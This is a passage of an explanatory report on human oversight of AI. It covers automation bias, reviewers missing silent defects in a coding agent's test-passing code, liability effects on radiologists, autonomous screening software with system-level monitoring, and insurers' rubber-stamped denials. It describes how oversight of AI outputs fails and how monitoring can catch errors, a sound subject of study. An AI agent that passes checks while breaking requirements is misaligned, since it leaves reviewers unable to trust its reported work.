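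Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Their score implies that they rejected at least 10% of the AI's correct answers, and about 21% if they all caught its one mistake. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, so participants caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught on average by accepting or rejecting at random.

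From the second block onwards, participants outperformed the AI but did worse than people working unaided. The study therefore found two kinds of failure, since human review worsened a good AI's results and a bad AI's advice worsened people's performance. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the combination beats the AI alone, or if it does no worse than the unaided human. A hospital that adopted the second standard could meet it even while its reviewers were worsening the results of a very good system.

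A popular remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. Half of the participants did this. In the last block they caught 52% of the errors, against 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected them to do better. The difference is little more than one recording per person, so it is weak evidence that the remedy backfires, but there was no sign of a benefit overall. Participants' unaided accuracy held steady throughout, but their confidence in their own answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

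Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline before being asked, and 18 did when asked directly. The laboratory setting may explain some of this, since there was no patient present and the order of the blocks never varied. But a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is also hard to see when cases arrive one at a time and nobody reveals the right answers. Someone comparing all the outputs with confirmed diagnoses would notice it easily. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of monitoring systemic oversight, as opposed to the real-time oversight of a radiologist correcting one report.

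### People checking AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, give reviewers more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills a coding agent and six small tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the test covered only basic functions.

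Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). Catch rates rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of error mattered even more than skill, with catch rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A checkpoint can therefore have a moderate overall catch rate even if reviewers miss almost all errors of some types.

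People who missed a defect were usually confident in the final code, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of these cases. Their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had missed something. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

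The study also suggests that a log of clicks would give a court poor evidence of a reviewer's care, and that a log of time spent would be somewhat better. Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though presumably some of the difference went into repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups.

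A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had actually performed, and the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could also explain some of that increase.

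Better displays do not necessarily help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan and take over the browser, but they and the agent still got the wrong result in 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In the earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

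Outside the laboratory, reviewers also have other work to do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents professionally, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut saves a lot of reading but misses silent defects, which pass the tests. The developers also oversaw the agent at other stages, for example by configuring it beforehand and planning the task with it, which may prevent errors that are hard to find in finished code.

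### Does responsibility make people check harder?

The doctors and programmers in these experiments had little to lose by missing an error, and they might have caught more if someone had held them responsible. The best-known support for this idea comes from flight simulations by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 2000. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants who were responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, verified the automated advice more and made better decisions. In another simulation from 2000, a second crew member gave no protection against automation bias. Teaching people about the bias worked better than prompting them to verify.

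Kupfer and colleagues ran a similar study with AI in recruitment. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants and the participants chose five. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

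One group received only basic instructions. A second also learned that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third learned that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The third group did report feeling more responsible.

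The warning about errors led to more checking. On the first task, participants who received it opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. Those told about their responsibility opened 10.5, which was not a statistically significant increase. A real effect is still possible, since the confidence interval runs from about four fewer pages to eight more. Neither message led to significantly better choices, but all the groups already averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so they had little room to improve. Participants warned about errors rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did.

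Kupfer and colleagues point to older research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer for how it turned out. If the same is true of AI review, negligence has an advantage over strict liability in motivating an individual reviewer, because liability for negligence depends on whether the person took reasonable care. That advantage depends on courts being able to tell careful work from a mere signature. But this research does not explain the recruitment result very well, because the third group expected questions about its reasoning. The result may be better explained by Kupfer and colleagues' other suggestion, that people in experiments already expect the researchers to judge them, so one more reminder adds little.

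### Which mistake attracts the blame?

Blame can change a reviewer's response bias as well as their effort. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that an output is wrong, A the penalty for accepting a wrong output and R the penalty for rejecting a right one. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected penalty rejects the output if q × A > (1 − q) × R, which means that

q > R / (A + R)

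If the penalties for accepting an error and for wrongly overriding the AI are equal, the reviewer rejects outputs that are more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for accepting an error is 19 times as large, the reviewer rejects any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Overriding the AI may instead carry the larger penalty, perhaps because following it has become the standard of care. If that penalty is four times as large, the reviewer rejects an output only when it is more than 80% likely to be wrong, and so lets many suspected errors through.

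Neither shift makes the reviewer better at recognising errors. A shift is useful only if it brings the ratio of the penalties closer to the ratio of the harms. If patients sued over missed cancers but never over unnecessary tests, a doctor would be pushed towards more false overrides, whichever error does more harm. Blame can improve sensitivity only by motivating the reviewer to look harder, which works only if there is something to find and enough time to find it.

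Almog's experiment shows how the wrong kind of scrutiny can increase false overrides. He paid 220 people to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". They gave their own answer first, then saw the answer of an AI they knew was 85% accurate. At the end, everyone had a short video call with a researcher to learn whether they had earned a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half also knew the researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

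The people who expected this review switched to the AI's answer in 39.5% of rounds instead of 44%, and their final accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog calculates that they rejected advice that was right 85% of the time and kept their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. They didn't spend significantly longer on their decisions. Some may have caught an AI error they would otherwise have accepted, but the extra false overrides outweighed this. An employer who tries to detect rubber-stamping by monitoring how often staff agree with an AI system could produce the same result.

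The observer in this experiment looked at people's use of AI rather than their mistakes. In other settings, following AI may look better than overruling it. Almog cites evidence from Alex Albright that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges from blame when they make a visible mistake. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and the defendant reoffends, the judge can't defend the decision by citing the algorithm.

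Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested something closer to a fine for errors. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In one part of the experiment, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

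Haduong and Smith expected the threatened loss to make people use advice better, but people mostly used it worse. The catch rate, meaning how often people kept a correct judgment when the AI's advice was wrong, fell by 6% among participants who saw no explanation for the advice and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. The second group also made more false overrides, keeping a wrong first answer when the advice was correct. These differences may be due to chance, because pressure did not predict either measure in the statistical models. Time limits had the largest negative effect, and people rushed even when they had time left.

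In both experiments, extra effort was unlikely to improve accuracy much. People typically spot fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. Almog chose a task where trying harder makes little difference to isolate people's concern for their image. The results are therefore more informative about how pressure changes people's willingness to trust advice than about whether it makes them look for evidence. The recruitment experiment is a fairer test of the second question, because careful reading would have revealed the dashboard's mistakes. Responsibility may still help reviewers catch more errors when the evidence is available, but neither this experiment nor the flight simulations give reason to expect a large effect.

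### From a lost bonus to a lawsuit

Losing 80 cents or talking to a stranger for two minutes is very different from facing a lawsuit that could end a career. Larger stakes might motivate people to check much more thoroughly, but they might also frighten people into ordering needless tests or deferring to whichever answer is easier to defend. Experiments cannot threaten participants with ruin, so they cannot show on their own which effect would be stronger.

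Penalties in the laboratory are also unusually certain. In the hotel-review task, every wrong answer reduced the participant's pay. A doctor or bank employee may make many errors that nobody discovers, and any claim may arrive years later and fall on an employer or insurer. A large but unlikely penalty can influence the next decision less than a small, certain one. Reviewers also learn little about which checking habits are effective when the outcome arrives so late. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, saw their results before starting the second round.

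There is little evidence from people with real responsibilities. Haduong and Smith describe a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to poorer use of AI advice. The managers only reported what they would do. Almog cites his own work with other economists on professional tennis umpires, whose calls the Hawk-Eye camera system could overrule in public. The prospect of correction could improve the umpires' performance, but it also shifted their response bias by changing how much they minded one kind of mistake compared with another. The umpires had reputations at stake, but they made the first decision and the machine corrected them, which reverses the usual arrangement at an AI checkpoint.

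Fear of blame also cannot create most of the conditions an individual reviewer needs to catch errors. A radiologist can try to concentrate, but cannot shorten the reading list or find out alone which of last month's readings were wrong. If only the radiologist is liable, they may be able to respond to that pressure only by trusting the software more or trusting it less.

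## In medical diagnosis, does malpractice risk put doctors where AI errors are caught?

Doctors can already be sued for their errors, a kind of penalty that laboratory experiments cannot impose. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists, more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Leonard Berlin studied malpractice suits in the Chicago area in the 1990s and found that most of those against radiologists alleged a missed diagnosis, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Berlin explained that these cases are hard to defend because once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves and wonder why a trained specialist did not.

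AI software may flag an abnormality that the radiologist then fails to report. Some hospitals store the software's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer can later show a jury that the radiologist had a warning.

### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how much such a warning matters. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, they asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In another, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes five versions of the story. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI either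 found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants were told how often the AI was wrong.

Bernstein and colleagues used the brain bleed case again in a second experiment, with 282 participants, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. Their preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a brain scan to check for bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist reads it without the AI, then again with it, and reaches the same wrong conclusion both times.

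| What jurors read about the brain bleed | Experiment | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | *NEJM AI* | 56% |
| AI also missed it | *NEJM AI* | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses things | *NEJM AI* | about 33% |
| AI found it | *NEJM AI* | nearly 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read once | *Nature Health* | 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read before and after | *Nature Health* | 53% |

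The radiologist missed the bleed in every row. Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when an AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI, but an AI that also missed it made little difference. They were therefore harshest when the radiologist overrode a correct AI and more lenient when the radiologist failed to notice the AI's error, even though human review exists mainly to catch such errors.

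Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and call a healthy scan abnormal. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary follow-up test, so a radiologist who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would call a scan abnormal whenever either they or the AI suspected something. This policy should help radiologists catch abnormalities that the software misses, but discourage them from correcting its false alarms. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, warns of the second effect in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, saying that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests and everyone pays for them. Both effects are predictions, since neither experiment observed radiologists at work.

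### What the verdicts would teach a hospital

A hospital has reason to have its AI's error rates ready for court. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when told the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it marks as normal that are abnormal). 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that telling jurors the AI's false discovery rate (the share of scans it flags that are normal) also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is perfect until they learn otherwise. Jurors may also have reasoned that if software with a low error rate missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

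This lesson could lead to useful checking, because a hospital that wants a convincing false omission rate for its own patients has to follow up scans that the AI called normal, which is a form of audit sampling. But the hospital could instead quote the manufacturer's figure without checking any scans.

The other lesson is to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result. Doing so cut the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by 22 percentage points (the sample sizes imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33), a relative drop of 29%. That brought the share close to the 56% in the version without AI. The extra reading caught nothing, so the whole reduction is shield value. In the earlier worked example, the firm preferred sign-off review to targeted review once proof of review cut its payouts by more than about 22%. Jurors' opinions do not translate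 directly into payouts, but the effect is large enough to make such a switch from targeted to sign-off review plausible.

It is less clear that reading first would help patients. In an interview with the trade journal AJMC (2026), Bernstein recommends it as a protection against automation bias. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) cites other radiology research suggesting that people judge more independently when the AI gives its opinion second. But in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, forming a view first did not help participants catch more errors. The *Nature Health* experiment measured only verdicts. A hospital that adopted the practice would also pay for the extra reading on every scan, including those with almost nothing to find.

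Reading twice may not reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. According to another AJMC (2026) article, nobody has tested whether it does.

The participants also read written cases, without hearing rival medical experts or deliberating with other jurors. A real jury has to decide together, so a shift from 75% to 53% in individual opinions could change most verdicts or only a few. Most malpractice claims settle privately, out of court, which is why the study used invented cases. Settlements presumably reflect what lawyers expect juries to do, but lawyers also consider the size of the damages and the cost of a trial.

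### Why the claim reaches the doctor

Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins University's business school, and two co-authors argue in *JAMA Health Forum* that AI places an almost superhuman burden on physicians (summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them responsible for deciding when to override it. An opaque system gives them little help with that decision. The article cites research in which people considered physicians more liable for bad outcomes than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators.

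Radiologists expect much the same. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Product-liability claims have also been rare in Europe. Wei and colleagues cite a count of only 547, for all products, in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They attribute this partly to the cost of litigation, which rises with technical complexity. This cost gives patients another reason to sue the doctor rather than the manufacturer.

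Myers and colleagues want hospitals to take on more of the work by providing checklists for evaluating AI advice, keeping records that link the use of AI to patients' outcomes, and training doctors on simulated cases. The records are the most promising, since a hospital that pools thousands of cases can see patterns in the AI's errors that its doctors would miss. Checklists are riskier, since they could add steps for doctors without giving them any more information for judging the AI's advice.

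### Is it legally safer to follow the machine?

Wei and colleagues claim that following an AI system's recommendation is the safer legal choice for doctors, and support this with a simple model. Let L be the doctor's loss from being solely liable, p the probability that the AI is right, and s the share of L that the doctor bears after following advice that turns out to be wrong. The rest falls on the manufacturer. A doctor who agrees with the AI has an expected loss of (1 − p) × s × L. A doctor who disagrees pays the full L whenever the AI was right, so the expected loss is p × L. Agreeing is therefore safer if

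p > s / (1 + s)

A doctor who would bear the whole loss should agree with any AI that is right more than half of the time, and if the manufacturer would bear half of the loss, that threshold falls to a third. Wei and colleagues note that regulators would be unlikely to certify such a poor system. They worry that doctors would stop thinking for themselves and use agreement with the AI as a defence.

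The model leaves out what the doctor knows about the patient. Under the earlier rule for weighing penalties, a doctor who would bear half the loss overrules the AI only when the chance that it is wrong about that patient is more than two-thirds. The model also treats all harm alike, although a wrongly flagged scan usually carries less legal risk than a missed tumour.

Experiments on treatment decisions give the claim some support. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would increase their liability by following AI advice that departed from standard care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli,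 Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers also recruited German physicians.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who deteriorated after receiving a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table below rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

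| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, a doctor's rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whether or not the dose was standard. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement made more difference for nonstandard doses, raising the rating by 0.76 points. When the AI agreed, they rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose as highly as one who gave the standard dose.

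These effects are modest, and every average rating is above the midpoint of the scale. The lowest ratings went to doctors who gave nonstandard care when the AI had advised standard care. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, raters judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. So on this evidence, doctors have little reason to fear rejecting unusual advice. The participants answered in 2023 and 2024, and their view of AI may have changed since.

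Wei and colleagues think doctors could examine an AI system's advice as they would a colleague's opinion if the system explained its conclusions. Doctors might then be less tempted to agree automatically, although a clearer display did not make people meaningfully more accurate in the Microsoft studies of a web agent.

### Reading by risk in Sweden

Jurors' opinions show where blame falls, but MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, comes closer to showing where a second look is useful. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

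In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software first scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the original images, while others grew afterwards. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall.

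| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the new arrangement also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%. That reduction in workload implies about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so roughly one examination in eight had a second reader.

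The trial found AI-supported reading non-inferior on interval cancers, meaning that it was not worse than reading without AI by more than a margin chosen in advance, here 20%. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the upper end fell below the limit of 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University promised fewer missed cancers in its headline, which overstates the certainty of a difference of 11 cases.

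The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had far more than 11 fewer interval cancers. Many were probably cancers that a later screening round would have found, and finding them two years earlier is valuable if they are dangerous. Some may never have harmed the woman, so treating them would not have helped her.

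MASAI nevertheless provides strong evidence that a screening programme can remove most second readings without a large increase in missed cancers. Like the German study, it doesn't show the radiologists' catch rate, which here is the share of cancers with low scores that the single reader found anyway. The trial also can't separate the benefit of moving the second reader from that of the software's marks, because the AI group had both.

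The *Nature Health* experiment and MASAI suggest different ways for hospitals to use radiologists' time. The jurors in the experiment favoured a radiologist who spent more time on a scan, regardless of the odds of finding anything. In MASAI, the Swedish programme, radiologists spent less time on most scans and more on the doubtful ones. A hospital with a fixed number of radiologists can't do both for long. The comparison isn't exact, since one radiologist reading a scan twice differs from two people each reading it once, and an emergency brain scan differs from a screening mammogram.

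Results like these could also change the legal position. Before MASAI, a woman whose cancer was missed after a single reading could argue that a careful programme would have used two readers. The programme can now cite a randomised trial in its defence. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care does not require a second reading that prevents little harm. It is unclear whether a jury would accept this defence in a case brought by the family of a woman whose tumour was visible, and none of the experiments tested this.

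### When no radiologist reads the image

A programme could go further and let software report normal images without a radiologist. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish test of this idea on 1,961 hospital chest X-rays, of which 730 were normal. When the researchers set the software to detect at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, it could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the normal ones, depending on the exact threshold. It also had a lower rate of critical misses than the radiologists' original reports.

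The software's sensitivity threshold determines whether it would be worthwhile for a human to check the images it clears. At 98% sensitivity, the software would clear about 385 normal X-rays and roughly 25 abnormal ones, so about 6% of the cleared images would be abnormal. At 99.9%, the strictest setting in the study, it would clear about 180 normal X-rays and about one abnormal one. A radiologist checking those images would have about one abnormality to find and could raise a false alarm on any of the 180 normal X-rays.

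Counting errors may not be enough to compare the software with radiologists, because the software's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's symptoms and history, which the software doesn't use. He concludes that software working alone needs to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

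Europe already permits such software. Before a company can sell a medical device there, the device needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets EU requirements. In April 2022, Oxipit obtained one for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it is highly confident that they are normal. Oxipit estimated that this could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, according to *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022). Sectra, a medical-imaging company, has since bought Oxipit. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software now signs off normal studies and sends all others to a radiologist.

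Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Vara relies on the German study of 463,094 women, but the AI in that study supported radiologists rather than replacing them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Screening programmes can use the software this way only if their national guidelines allow it, and some forbid it.

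Vara attributes the approval mainly to the software's monitoring system, which tracks changes in the X-ray equipment and each site's cancer-detection and recall rates. If these go outside set limits, the site returns to full human reading. Nine months earlier, Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reported a debate in which the radiologist Warren Gefter said that sufficiently reliable monitoring of this kind did not exist. Such monitoring suits faults that affect many images at once, such as the equipment upgrade that tripled one product's recall rate, but is less suited to finding cancers in images that nobody reads, because those cancers may come to light only years later. A programme could find some of them sooner by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images.

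American hospitals have less freedom. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to diagnose eye disease without a doctor in 2018, but it typically clears chest X-ray software for use with a radiologist. The terms for one product, qXR-Detect, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, forbid users to treat its output as the primary interpretation. The FDA's recent steps concern software that drafts reports for a radiologist to approve. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two such products, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November. Breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit a company to sell the product.

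Some hospital leaders want to change this. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that AI could replace many radiologists if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, he would have AI read screening mammograms first and radiologists check only those it flags as abnormal. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic.

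Katz named regulation as the obstacle, and regulation alone is enough to explain why American radiologists still read every X-ray. The difference between Europe and the United States is therefore weak evidence about the effect of malpractice risk. If the FDA approved autonomous reading and American hospitals still required a radiologist's signature, liability would be a more likely explanation, though custom and payment rules could also contribute.

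Requiring a doctor to sign off on every image might also make the results worse. According to an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, as summarised by Medical Economics, when AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also tends to outperform the two together. But this depends on how doctors and AI work together. In MASAI, radiologists and software together did at least as well as two radiologists without it.

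### Does fear of lawsuits change care?

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they depart from good practice solely to reduce the risk of lawsuits and complaints. They may order tests that the patient doesn't need or turn away patients with risky conditions. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary caution, such as ordering an extra test because a difficult case calls for one. Doctors may order the same scan for either reason, so researchers can't identify defensive medicine by counting scans. They need to compare similar patients whose doctors face different legal risks.

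The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber made such a comparison in the American military in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their family members could. Everyone could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, more service members went to civilian hospitals and so gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber compared the change in service members' care with the change in their families' care.

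They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, but called the evidence suggestive. If the estimate is right, the threat of lawsuits changes what doctors do, and at least some of the extra care achieves little. The effect could be larger for doctors who face lawsuits personally, because families who sue over military care sue the federal government, not the doctor.

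Frakes and Gruber's study wasn't about AI, however, and spending is a broad measure. A hospital could spend 5% more because each doctor orders a few more tests, without changing how it assigns reviewers. The mock-juror experiments show that people blame radiologists less when they have read a scan twice, but not that any hospital has introduced a second reading for that reason. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* experiment, says that hospitals could use its results when they choose software, design a workflow or decide whether to settle a claim. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to track how hospitals assign radiologists before and after a change in legal risk, as Frakes and Gruber did with spending.

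## Does a doctor's signature catch wrongful insurance denials?

A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment keeps the money unless somebody objects, whereas a hospital that misses a cancer gains nothing and risks a lawsuit. Many American states therefore require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. This doctor, called a medical director, works for the insurer and is supposed to read the patient's records and judge whether the care was medically necessary.

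### Signing in batches at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to investigate how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, carried out this review. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") is more than a decade old and much simpler than modern AI. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and sent those that didn't match to a medical director to deny. The directors signed these denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

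According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time, roughly 3,000 every working day.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they denied payment rather than care. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that colleagues used the system to reject claims quickly, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created it, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims.

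If that is right, the signature could catch almost no wrongful denials. A diagnosis code cannot show why a particular patient needed a test, and the doctors did not see the records that could show it. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

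One such case doesn't establish how often PxDx was wrong. Muney says that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and nobody has published a check of a random sample. But the system clearly changed which claims were worth refusing. Denying a claim after a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which would not have covered a proper review.

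The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members have sued in California, alleging that PxDx violates the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The case was still pending in September 2026.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth is accused of replacing its doctors entirely with software. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans now cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and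 his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements and that the tool has a 90% error rate. Potter, a critic of the industry, explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it is weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum division told Becker's, a trade publication, that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

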